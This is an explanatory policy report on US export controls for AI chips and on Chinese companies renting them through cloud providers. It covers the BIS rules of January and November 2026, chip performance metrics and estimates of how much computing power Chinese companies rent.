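# Should US cloud providers be barred from renting export-controlled AI chips to Chinese companies?

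## What does it mean to rent an export-controlled chip?

The United States controls exports of the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI). A company that wants to ship one to China needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, and BIS normally refuses licences for the newest chips. These controls developed around physical shipments, but cloud computing lets customers pay to use distant machines over the internet, so a company in Shanghai can use the same chips without possessing them. US law allowed this for years. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) described such rentals in May 2026 as perfectly legal, even from data centres inside the United States. Since 19 November 2026, a BIS rule has restricted rentals from data centres abroad, but not from those in the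 United States.

### How a rental works

The simplest form of rental is infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the customer gets raw computing capacity and runs its own software on it. Suppose a developer in Shanghai wants to train a language model. It signs a contract for a cluster of hundreds or thousands of servers, each typically holding eight AI chips, with fast cables between them so that they can work together on one job. Contracts can last from a few hours to several years. In Southeast Asia, according to Tan, Chinese customers have reserved capacity for five to seven years. The developer's engineers log in remotely, install their software, and copy their training data and code to the provider's storage. Then they start the run, which may take weeks. When it finishes, they download the weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model, and give up access to the machines.

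That download is technically easy. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up two terabytes, which a ten-gigabit-per-second line can transfer in under half an hour. Afterwards the developer has everything the chips produced and keeps it even if the contract is cancelled. For inference, which means running a finished model, the developer instead uploads the weights and needs the cluster for as long as it serves users, so a provider can stop the service at once by cutting off the account.

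A customer that rents a chip never possesses it, so it cannot resell the chip, take it apart or build it into a weapon. Tan notes that some military uses, such as autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions, still need chips on site, but that rented chips are more than adequate for training frontier models and for intelligence analysis.

In two other kinds of cloud service, the provider does more of the work. With platform as a service (PaaS), the provider also manages the operating system and the tools for building models, while the customer supplies the data and the model design. With software as a service (SaaS), the customer only uses a finished application or model. Someone in Shanghai using an American chatbot is using export-controlled chips remotely, but cannot choose which model they run and receives only the chatbot's answers.

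In the debate over Chinese customers, renting a chip mostly means IaaS, but PaaS would be the obvious way around a rule that covered only IaaS. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out that a company that rents bare servers to train a model could train the same model on a managed platform. The brief therefore recommends that the Senate version of RASA, a bill to give BIS authority over remote access, also cover PaaS.

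### Why the US controls these chips

BIS justifies its controls first on military grounds. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) aimed to restrict China's ability to obtain technology for modernising its armed forces. The November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), lists more dangers, including weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation. (BIS writes "SI", for Super Intelligence, where nearly everyone else writes AI, because an executive order changed the official term.) BIS also cited the need to maintain American technological superiority when it loosened one of its controls in January 2026.

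The bureau uses two lists. The Commerce Control List describes items, and each entry has a control number, a technical specification and a set of licence requirements. The entry for advanced AI chips is 3A090. The Entity List names foreign parties, and exports to them need a licence that BIS usually refuses. A firm on the Entity List may have affiliates that are not on it. BIS wrote a rule to cover such affiliates but then suspended it for a year, until 9 November 2026 unless it chose to extend the suspension (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). This gap matters less for AI chips, because the 3A090 controls apply to China as a destination and to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent there, whether or not BIS has named it.

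### How BIS measures a chip

Whether a chip falls under 3A090 depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillions of operations it can perform per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Bit length is the number of binary digits used to represent each number. Chips process shorter, less precise numbers faster, and the regulation uses whichever bit length gives the highest TPP.

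Take Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023. On 8-bit numbers its peak speed is about 1,979 trillion operations per second:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

On 16-bit numbers the H100 runs at half its 8-bit speed, about 989.5 trillion operations per second, and 989.5 × 16 gives the same TPP of about 15,800. TPP multiplies speed by bit length so that a manufacturer cannot lower a chip's score by quoting its speed at another precision. It ignores the doubled speed that Nvidia also advertises, which assumes that the chip can skip half of the calculations. The main threshold in 3A090 is 4,800, so the H100 scores more than three times the threshold. A second test divides TPP by the chip's area to catch smaller chips that have a lot of computing power for their size.

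TPP describes a single chip, so to compare whole stocks of different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same computing power. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that Google owns around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, although most of that power comes from chips Google designed itself. Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the total at the end of 2025, or a little over a million H100-equivalents on the same figures. That count leaves out smuggled chips and everything Chinese companies rent abroad, so it underestimates the computing power they can use.

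The conversion depends on the job. In training, a chip processes a great many pieces of text at once, and each number it fetches from memory serves in many calculations; the limit is usually arithmetic, and TPP is a fair guide. In inference a model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read through the model's weights again. The limit is then often memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor. Nvidia's published specifications show how far apart the two conversions can lie:

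| Chip | TPP | H100-equivalents by TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | H100-equivalents by bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | about 2,400 | 0.15 | 4,000 | 1.2 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 1 | 3,350 | 1 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 1 | 4,800 | 1.4 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | 2.3 | 8,000 | 2.4 |

The H20, which Nvidia designed for China to fit under the export thresholds, is equivalent to about a seventh of an H100 for training and somewhat more than one H100 for some inference. Real workloads fall between these two figures, because a provider serving many users at once can use each reading of the model's weights for several of them. Chips also don't always reach their rated speed, a caveat Epoch AI attaches to its finding that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China. Any single figure for how many H100-equivalents China owns or rents is therefore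 a rough estimate.

### What China may buy

Until January 2026, BIS reviewed applications to sell such chips to China under a presumption of denial. On 15 January, it published a rule (Federal Register, 2026) that replaced this with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The rule covers both training and inference. It names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples, and the limits are just above the MI325X's specifications. The B200 exceeds both limits, and the presumption of denial still applies to Blackwell chips.

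Case-by-case review comes with many conditions. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any American order, and an independent US laboratory must test each shipment. For each model of chip, China may receive no more than half the computing power that American users have received. Several conditions concern renting. If the Chinese buyer is itself a cloud provider, the exporter must give BIS a list of the intended IaaS customers from China and six other countries, and verify that the buyer will not pass on model weights trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the application. BIS therefore already asks about remote users of the chips it licenses for China. Case-by-case review applies only to exports to China. If a Chinese company wants H200s for its own data centre in Malaysia, for example, the presumption of denial remains.

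In July, US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Beijing had been blocking imports, but it relented somewhat in August, when ByteDance and Tencent, two of China's largest internet companies, took their first deliveries. The US reportedly licensed up to 100,000 chips for each company, but most had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reported that they had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

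The trade then stopped again. In its third quarter, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper-generation chips, a group that includes the H200. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, discussed those sales on an earnings call on 17 November. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported that the company was no longer shipping the chips, and Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026) noted that Nvidia had also left Chinese data centre revenue out of its next forecast. In early December Jensen Huang, back as chief executive, was still defending licensed sales as a way to preserve American influence, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

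In late 2026, a Chinese developer can in principle buy an H200, though it has trouble getting one in practice. It cannot lawfully import a Blackwell chip, but it can rent one housed in an American data centre.

### Whose cloud, and where

"US cloud" can mean a company or a place, and people who argue about Chinese access often slide from one to the other. A US provider is a cloud company with its headquarters in the United States, wherever its machines stand. A US-located data centre stands on American soil, whoever owns it. American providers run large data centres abroad; Tan puts the investment of the biggest ones in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand at more than $21 billion. Foreign companies can likewise operate in the United States. Crossing the two distinctions gives four cases:

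| | Data centre in the United States | Data centre overseas |
|---|---|---|
| **US provider** | Within the question. The November 2026 rule does not restrict it. | Within the question. The November 2026 rule requires a licence for large volumes. |
| **Foreign provider** | Outside the question. The November 2026 rule does not restrict it. | Outside the question. The November 2026 rule requires a licence for large volumes. |

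The question of barring US providers covers the top row of the table. The November 2026 rule instead distinguishes cases by column. BIS described the rule's aim as stopping companies from getting round the chip controls through data centres in third countries (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026), and the provider's nationality makes little difference to that aim.

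A ban on US providers alone would keep Chinese customers from using an American company's site in Malaysia but not a foreign company's site in Virginia. As Tan described the law in May 2026, selling a chip to a company that operates in the United States is not an export, even if the buyer is a subsidiary of a foreign parent. On that account, the American arm of a Chinese cloud company could buy Blackwell chips and rent them out from within the United States. A ban based on location would block those rentals but would not affect the American company in Malaysia, where only the November 2026 rule applies.

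The question is whether the United States should forbid cloud companies headquartered there to rent export-controlled AI chips to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, whether the chips are in the United States or overseas. The answer need not be the same for both locations. It depends first on how much of the threat would remain through overseas data centres, because a ban achieves little if a customer turned away in Virginia can rent the same chips in Japan. It also depends on how much computing power Chinese companies rent from US providers and what they can do with it. Any benefit must be weighed against what the United States would lose from a ban, including business, bargaining power with Beijing and what American agencies can learn from having Chinese developers on American machines.

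## What does US law already forbid?

US law already bars American cloud providers from knowingly supporting certain weapons programmes and foreign military intelligence, whether with goods or computing services. The November 2026 rule added a licence requirement for large rentals from overseas data centres. But an American provider may still rent any number of Blackwell chips in a Virginia data centre to an ordinary Chinese company without asking BIS, because of what counts as an export.

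### Why a rental is not an export

BIS gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which defines an export mainly as sending an item out of the United States. An item can be a physical good, software, or technology, meaning know-how for making or using something. A customer in Shanghai who logs in to a server in Virginia receives no chip, and normally no controlled software or know-how either.

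In January 2009, long before it controlled AI chips, BIS concluded in an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud is not subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the rules it enforces. The provider sells a service and ships nothing. If the provider sends the customer controlled software to make the service work, that is still an export of the software. When customers download their results, BIS regards them, not the provider, as the exporter. Companies can ask BIS how its rules apply to their business, and it publishes some of the answers as advisory opinions. The law firm Wiley recounts the main ones in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

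In 2011, BIS applied the same reasoning to a provider's staff. Letting a foreigner in the United States see controlled technology normally counts as an export to that person's country, but BIS decided that a cloud provider does not make such an export when its foreign administrators maintain systems that hold customers' data. In 2014, BIS reaffirmed its position on computing capacity. Wiley adds that BIS similarly allows foreigners to remotely use software on American servers, provided they cannot download it and do not receive code, a licence key or controlled technology.

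When BIS first restricted AI chips in October 2022, it left these opinions in place. They apply to data centres anywhere, but BIS can at least control the shipment of chips to a data centre abroad, because that shipment is an export. A US data centre involves no such export, since most Nvidia chips are imported from factories in Taiwan and then stay in the data centre for their working life.

The customer's output does leave the country, especially the weights of a trained model. BIS could in principle control those weights, and it tried to in January 2025.

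### What providers may not support

Section 744.6 of the EAR restricts what "US persons" may do even when they export nothing. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under US law, their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. They need a licence to knowingly support the development or use of nuclear explosives, missiles, or chemical and biological weapons in the countries the section names. Since 2021 they have also needed a licence to support military-intelligence organisations in China and several other countries. "Support" includes performing any contract or service that the person knows may assist any of these uses or organisations, so it covers renting out servers with that knowledge.

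This restriction applies in both Virginia and Malaysia, but it is narrow. BIS defined military-intelligence users as the intelligence and reconnaissance bodies of armed forces, which leaves out most defence manufacturers and military universities. The restriction also applies only if the provider knows what the customer is doing, and a company that rents out bare servers does not usually look at what runs on them. The Entity List does not prevent these rentals, because it restricts only exports, and renting out a chip does not count as an export. Treasury sanctions do prohibit services to the people and companies whose assets they block, but few Chinese AI developers are among them. Tan counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries, which US law allowed.

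On 13 May 2025, BIS published a policy statement on how these restrictions apply to training AI models for companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. If the parties know that such a model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, an exporter may need a licence to ship chips to the overseas cloud provider that will train it. A provider may also need a licence to use chips it already has for this training, and any US person may need one to support it.

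The guidance created no new prohibition, but it made it harder for providers to claim they didn't know that training a model can count as support. Providers could still rent chips to a Chinese company building a commercial chatbot, even if the army might later use the finished model, as long as they didn't know of such a use.

### Earlier attempts to restrict rentals

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its chip controls to Chinese-owned companies outside China. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia now needed a licence to buy an H100, but not to rent one from a nearby data centre. BIS was aware of this, and in the same rule it asked the public how it might deal with Chinese developers who use infrastructure as a service (IaaS) to train large models with military uses. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring providers to check the identity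 of foreign customers, and the House of Representatives has since passed the Remote Access Security Act (RASA), but neither has become law.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) went furthest in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, with its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have required a licence for advanced chips almost everywhere, with exceptions for close allies and quotas for most other countries. It dealt with rentals by attaching conditions to the chips. Under one condition, described in a note by the law firm Hogan Lovells, certain buyers in 18 allied countries and territories, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, would have had to certify that they would not transfer the chips outside that group. The certificate expressly covered access through IaaS. For shipments above 253 million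 TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, BIS would have had to receive the certificate before the chips were shipped.

Large data centres elsewhere could apply for approval as trusted users. According to *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, this system would have largely stopped Chinese companies from renting foreign data centres. They could still have rented small volumes from third parties that bought chips under a country's quota or an exception for small orders.

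The Diffusion Rule also contained the only control that would have affected training inside the United States. It required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, meaning those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations whose weights had not been published. A Chinese company could still have trained such a model in Virginia, but it would have needed a licence to send the weights to China. The control would have covered very few Chinese models, because Chinese developers have published the weights of many of their best models and have mostly trained with far fewer operations.

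In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months, and the law firm Morrison Foerster says it was unclear during that time which parts still applied (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The November 2026 rule rescinded the earlier rule, including its control on model weights. For data centres in the US, the new rule therefore removed a restriction that BIS had never enforced and did not replace it.

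### How the November 2026 rule reaches a rental

BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told The Next Web, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The rule took effect on publication as an interim final rule, and the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027.

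The rule leaves the advisory opinions in place. It controls the chips according to what the data centre will do with them, rather than treating the rental as an export. Its central provision, a new section 744.24 of the EAR, requires anyone who exports advanced chips, re-exports them from one foreign country to another or transfers them within a foreign country to get a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide a significant volume of computing power to Chinese companies. A licence is also required if the computing power is for companies from Macau or the other countries under a US arms embargo, which include Russia and Iran.

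If a data centre near Osaka orders 2,000 B200s and the seller knows that the operator has promised half of them to a company in Hangzhou, the seller needs a licence before shipping. If the operator instead buys the chips for Japanese customers and signs the Hangzhou contract a year later, the operator needs the licence. Although the chips stay where they are, the EAR treat a change in an item's use within a foreign country as an in-country transfer. According to Morrison Foerster, this requirement applies to whoever has the chips at the time, even if they took no part in the original sale.

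The operator cannot avoid US controls by buying foreign-made servers. The EAR normally do not cover a foreign product if American components make up only a small share of its value. The new section removes that exemption for servers that contain a controlled chip. BIS also kept an older provision that applies US law to chips made abroad with American technology. Without it, much of Nvidia's Taiwanese output would not be covered.

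Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer this awareness if a person deliberately avoids the facts. A seller who never asks who will use a huge cluster in Johor is therefore taking a legal risk. BIS also expects exporters and data centres to investigate their customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them.

The rule covers indirect access too, so it still applies when a provider knowingly serves a Chinese customer through a Singaporean reseller. Coverage depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered. The rule therefore covers a Thai subsidiary of a Shenzhen company, but not a company that Chinese engineers founded in Singapore, as long as it has no parent in China, or one in which Chinese investors hold only a minority stake.

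BIS reviews providers' applications case by case. For Blackwell chips, this is more lenient than the presumption of denial that still applies to sales. A Chinese company that is unlikely to get approval to buy B200s for its own site in Malaysia can ask to rent them there from a provider, whose application BIS would review without that presumption.

A large class of users needs no licence. The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social media company shows each user, because BIS considers them less of a threat. A customer that switched from ranking videos to training a language model would need a licence for the new use. But this is hard to police because the same chips can do both, and an IaaS provider would have to inspect the work or take the customer's word for which it was doing.

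Data centres that already served Chinese companies when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions" rather than the more usual fine. This is probably because an operator that carries on as before makes no new export and no change of use, so BIS has nothing to license. But BIS can refuse the operator its next shipment of chips, which is a serious threat to a business that must keep buying newer hardware.

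### How much computing power needs a licence?

The rule defines a significant volume as more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved. Dividing by the TPP of a single chip gives the number of chips. For the H100:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

Newer chips reach the threshold sooner. The B300, the more powerful successor to the B200, is fastest on 4-bit numbers. In Nvidia's 72-chip racks, each B300 performs about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,000 × 4 = 60,000.

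| Chip | TPP | Chips at the threshold | Smallest installation above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | about 15,800 | about 760 | 95 eight-chip servers |
| B200 | about 36,000 | about 333 | 42 eight-chip servers |
| B300 | about 60,000 | about 200 | 3 racks of 72 chips |

The limit on B300s is tighter for training than it appears from these figures. Much training uses 8-bit numbers, and a B300 can do about 5,000 trillion operations per second on them. At that precision, 200 B300s do the work of only about 500 H100s.

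Even so, a customer can do much below the threshold, because TPP measures speed, not how long the chips run. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, reported that training its December 2024 model, V3, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s but slower connections. A customer with 750 H100s gets about 6.6 million chip-hours in a year, more than twice as many. The rule therefore does not prevent Chinese companies from training useful models on rented chips, though V3 is now two years old and well behind the frontier. It does keep them from renting the clusters of tens of thousands of chips that developers use to train frontier models, unless BIS agrees.

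The threshold applies to a data centre or to a group of "linked data centres". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, including over digital links. Without this provision, an operator could stay under the threshold by putting 700 H100s for the same customer in each of five neighbouring buildings. The big cloud companies run private networks between their sites and offer customers replication from one to another, so all their overseas sites might count as a single unit. A few hundred chips rented to Chinese companies in each country could then add up to a volume that needs a licence. The firm suggests that operators consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

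BIS has also left unclear whether Chinese customers' use should be added together. In its introduction to the rule, BIS refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" headquartered in China and elsewhere to volumes supplied to "companies". If three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s at one site, they exceed the threshold together but not separately. Morrison Foerster's advice to separate Chinese customers as a group is based on counting them together, which is the safer assumption for an operator. It is clearer that a customer can stay below the threshold by splitting its use among providers, for example by renting 700 H100s from each of four unconnected ones. It could hardly train one large model across the four sites, but it could easily use them to serve a finished one.

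### Licences for five countries

Separately, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS sees a higher than normal risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere, and the Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Under the same rule, governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and tighter chip controls. The rule came days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that US officials suspect of diverting chips to China.

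Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the country licence requirement. An exporter can ship B200s to an American provider's site in Malaysia without that licence if it files reports, which Stan describes as monthly. A Malaysian operator has to wait for a licence, so the rule gives American providers an advantage in a region where Chinese demand is strong.

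That exclusion applies only to the country licences. BIS describes no such exclusion in section 744.24, so an American provider needs the same licence as a local rival once its Malaysian site rents more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese companies.

### American providers at home and abroad

Section 744.24 requires a licence only when there is an export, a re-export or an in-country transfer. The EAR define an in-country transfer as a change of use or user within a foreign country. None of these happens when a provider buys chips in the United States and rents them out there, so the requirement does not apply, even though BIS writes that the section covers data centres "wherever located". BIS itself refers to "overseas" and "foreign" data centres when it explains the rule's purpose. Rogelberg (2026), in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*, likewise reported that access to data centres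 on American soil remains unrestricted.

For an American provider with a Chinese customer, the law at the end of 2026 works out as follows:

| Rental | In Virginia | In Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| 300 B200s for a chatbot | No licence needed | No licence needed, if this is the provider's only Chinese customer there and at linked sites |
| 10,000 B200s for a chatbot | No licence needed | Licence needed; BIS decides case by case |
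| 10,000 B200s for an online shop's recommendations | No licence needed | No licence needed |
| Any number, knowingly for Chinese military intelligence | Licence needed | Licence needed |

A ban on US providers would therefore change the rules much more for data centers in Virginia than for those in Malaysia. Abroad, it would replace case-by-case review with refusal and, depending on how Congress or BIS wrote it, might also cover small rentals and recommender systems. In the United States, it would outlaw rentals that now need no permission. The domestic part of the ban would also need a different legal basis, because there would be no shipment of chips abroad to which BIS could attach its control.

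### Were the earlier rentals legal?

In the rule, BIS also makes what Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that Chinese companies used remotely. A lot of money may depend on these assertions, because BIS could penalise exporters for shipments they made years ago if they already needed licences for some of those sites. Otherwise, BIS can act only on future conduct.

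BIS calls the new control a "logical extension of existing controls" and points out that exporters already needed a licence to send advanced chips abroad "for" entities with a Chinese parent. A prosecutor could argue that this older rule, which most people would take to cover chips that a Chinese company buys, also covers some chips that it rents. Suppose an operator in Johor orders 10,000 chips because one Chinese company has reserved all of them for seven years, and builds the site to that company's design. The prosecutor could argue that the chips were for the tenant from the start and that the lease disguised a sale.

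The evidence strongly suggests that US law does not already forbid ordinary rentals. Wiley states that before the rule, export controls did not bar data centres from giving remote access to users in places where the chips themselves could not be sent without a licence. BIS had said much the same in its advisory opinions. In October 2023 it also asked the public what to do about IaaS, which it would have had little reason to do if the law already forbade the practice. Congress worked on the same understanding. Representative Michael Lawler, who introduced RASA, told the House that physical export controls did not apply to remote access, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

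Even the rule's supporters tend to attribute the earlier rentals to a gap in the law. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule for closing "dangerous export control loopholes" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Jensen Huang objected to the word "loophole" in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, which Rogelberg quotes. He called remote access "a feature of the last policy" and said he saw "largely no difference" between using a chip remotely and having it. The two men disagree about whether the government meant to allow the rentals, but both descriptions imply that the rentals were allowed.

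The advisory opinions give less protection to an exporter that shipped chips for a single Chinese tenant. They concern providers that sell computing time, and they do not settle whether the exporter needed a licence to ship the chips. American companies that supplied or ran data centres for such tenants in Southeast Asia therefore have reason to worry. The question does not arise for rentals from data centres in the United States, since nobody exported the chips.

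## How much computing power do Chinese companies rent, and from whom?

Chinese companies probably rent about a million H100-equivalents, which would be more than a third of all the AI computing power they can use. Most of the chips are in Southeast Asia and other places outside the United States. About an eighth are in the United States, and most of those serve ByteDance. These figures are all estimates, because neither the cloud companies nor the US government has published a count. Analysts work from press reports and chip sales, and guess at whatever nobody has reported.

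### The known deals

The best-documented rentals come from Asian providers. In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train AI systems for finance and science. The following month, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion to use 15,000 B200s, or $80,000 per chip. Tan describes both deals in the Carnegie Endowment article on cloud computing.

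ByteDance then arranged a larger rental. In March 2026, Semafor's *ByteDance sidesteps US restrictions to buy Nvidia chips* (2026) relayed another Wall Street Journal report, that ByteDance had gained access to Blackwell chips by renting computing power from a company in Malaysia. TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* (2026) identifies the company as Aolani, a cloud operator. Under the plan, Aolani would own and run a cluster of 36,000 B200s in 500 racks, worth about $2.5 billion. *ByteDance's $2.5 billion Malaysia play exposes the limits of AI export controls* (2026) explains that ByteDance wanted the cluster for research and development outside mainland China, with the demand for AI features in TikTok in mind. Nvidia and US officials confirmed at the time that the arrangement was legal.

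All three deals far exceed the volume at which the November 2026 rule now requires a licence, which is about 333 chips for B200s. INF Tech's cluster is about seven times that size, and Aolani's is more than a hundred times that size.

Less is known about other rentals. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in several Southeast Asian data centres, according to the same Carnegie Endowment article. TechSpot reported a steady move offshore from April 2025, when the US tightened controls on Nvidia's H20 chip. A data centre executive in Singapore called it "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who wanted the best hardware without breaking the rules. Garcia Herrero (2026) writes in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that Chinese firms dominate the region's rental market for the latest American chips.

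A ban on US providers would not cover INF Tech's deal, Tencent's deal or the deal with Aolani, because none of the three providers is American. It might cover the other Southeast Asian leases, since TechSpot describes the operators as non-Chinese, which could mean local or American companies.

Less is public about rentals from US providers. In *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 episode of the ChinaTalk podcast, Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, named ByteDance as a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other clouds. Oracle also works with ByteDance on a cluster in Johor, in southern Malaysia. This may be the largest single rental, but estimates of its size vary widely.

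| Customer | Provider | Chips | H100-equivalents | US provider? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | Indonesian data centre | about 2,300 Blackwells | about 6,000 | No |
| Tencent | Japanese cloud company | 15,000 B200s | about 38,000 | No |
| ByteDance | Aolani, Malaysia | 36,000 B200s (planned) | about 90,000 | No |
| ByteDance | Oracle, in Johor, Malaysia | uncertain | uncertain | Yes, overseas |

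The table counts each Blackwell as 2.5 H100s. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a two-part estimate from spring 2026, takes that ratio from Epoch AI. The ratio is higher than the 2.3 implied by the B200's basic specification because the B200s in Nvidia's 72-chip racks run faster.

### Between 670,000 and nine million

The three deals with chip counts add up to only about 130,000 H100-equivalents. To find out how much more there might be, King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, set an upper and a lower bound. The upper bound starts from all the AI chips that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon had sold by the end of 2025, using Epoch AI's data, and removes those that a Chinese customer could not be renting:

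| Step | H100-equivalents left |
|---|---|
| All chips sold from 2022 to 2025 | about 20 million |
| Remove sales to China and to companies that do not run clouds | about 16 million |
| Remove chips set aside for leading US AI developers | about 11 million |
| Sort through a mixed category of Nvidia's remaining customers | about 9 million |

In the third step, King included data centres that opened as late as May 2026, because a chip sold in late 2025 may not be in use until the following spring. This allowed three to six months for testing and commissioning.

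The world's rentable stock is nine million H100-equivalents. Chinese companies would be using that much only if every other customer were using none, and Epoch AI points out that the big cloud companies rent out only part of what they own. King treats the figure as a ceiling on Chinese use and thinks the true number is probably much lower. If Chinese companies rent a million H100-equivalents, they take about a ninth of what is on the market, so there was plenty of room for them to rent more before the November 2026 rule.

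King got the lower bound, about 670,000, by adding up the deals that journalists had reported. King thinks the actual number is probably close to this if the reports are accurate. On these figures, even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be adding more than 60% to China's own computing power.

The number of rented chips actually running in May 2026 could have been below the "lower bound" of 670,000, even if the number under contract was above it. Press reports usually give the number of chips in a contract or a plan, and some of those chips arrive late or never. Aolani's 36,000 B200s, for example, were still a plan when the press wrote about them. On the other hand, the total misses every deal that no journalist discovered, which makes it too low.

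### A simulation that gives about a million

Aqib Zakaria, who wrote the first part of the ChinaTalk estimate, tried to allow for unreported deals by using a Monte Carlo simulation. Zakaria chose a range of plausible sizes for each known cluster. The range is narrow for INF Tech, whose chip count is known, and wide for the Oracle cluster in Johor. Zakaria also set ranges for Tencent's and Alibaba's projects in Southeast Asia, and for data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia, where the evidence included tender documents. The simulation runs many thousands of times. Each run picks a random size for each cluster from its range, adds up the sizes and multiplies the total by a factor for undiscovered rentals, which also has a range. The middle result was 1,026,000 H100-equivalents, and the range was 600,000 to 1.8 million.

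A simulation like this shows how uncertainty in its inputs adds up to uncertainty in the total, but it doesn't make the inputs more certain. The multiplier can't be checked because it represents deals nobody knows about, yet a multiplier of about 1.5 would be enough to raise King's 670,000 to Zakaria's million. Zakaria is most worried about "neoclouds", newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Zakaria had heard many stories of Chinese customers pressing them for capacity, but could not tell how many of these companies had agreed. News can also change the results a lot. The median in Zakaria's similar simulation of smuggled chips rose by 30% when prosecutors' allegations about one smuggling scheme became public.

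King and Zakaria relied on much the same press coverage, so an error in that coverage would affect both of their estimates. The fact that the estimates are fairly close is therefore limited reassurance. A figure based on billing records or electricity use would be more convincing, but nobody has published one.

### How rented chips compare with owned ones

Zakaria also estimated what Chinese companies own, which gives the rentals some scale:

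| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| **Total** | **2.8 million** | **1.8 to 4.8 million** |

On these figures, rentals are the largest source, at 36% of the total. They add 57% to the computing power China owns, or 75% if smuggled chips are excluded. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling is higher, at 660,000, which would slightly reduce the rented share.

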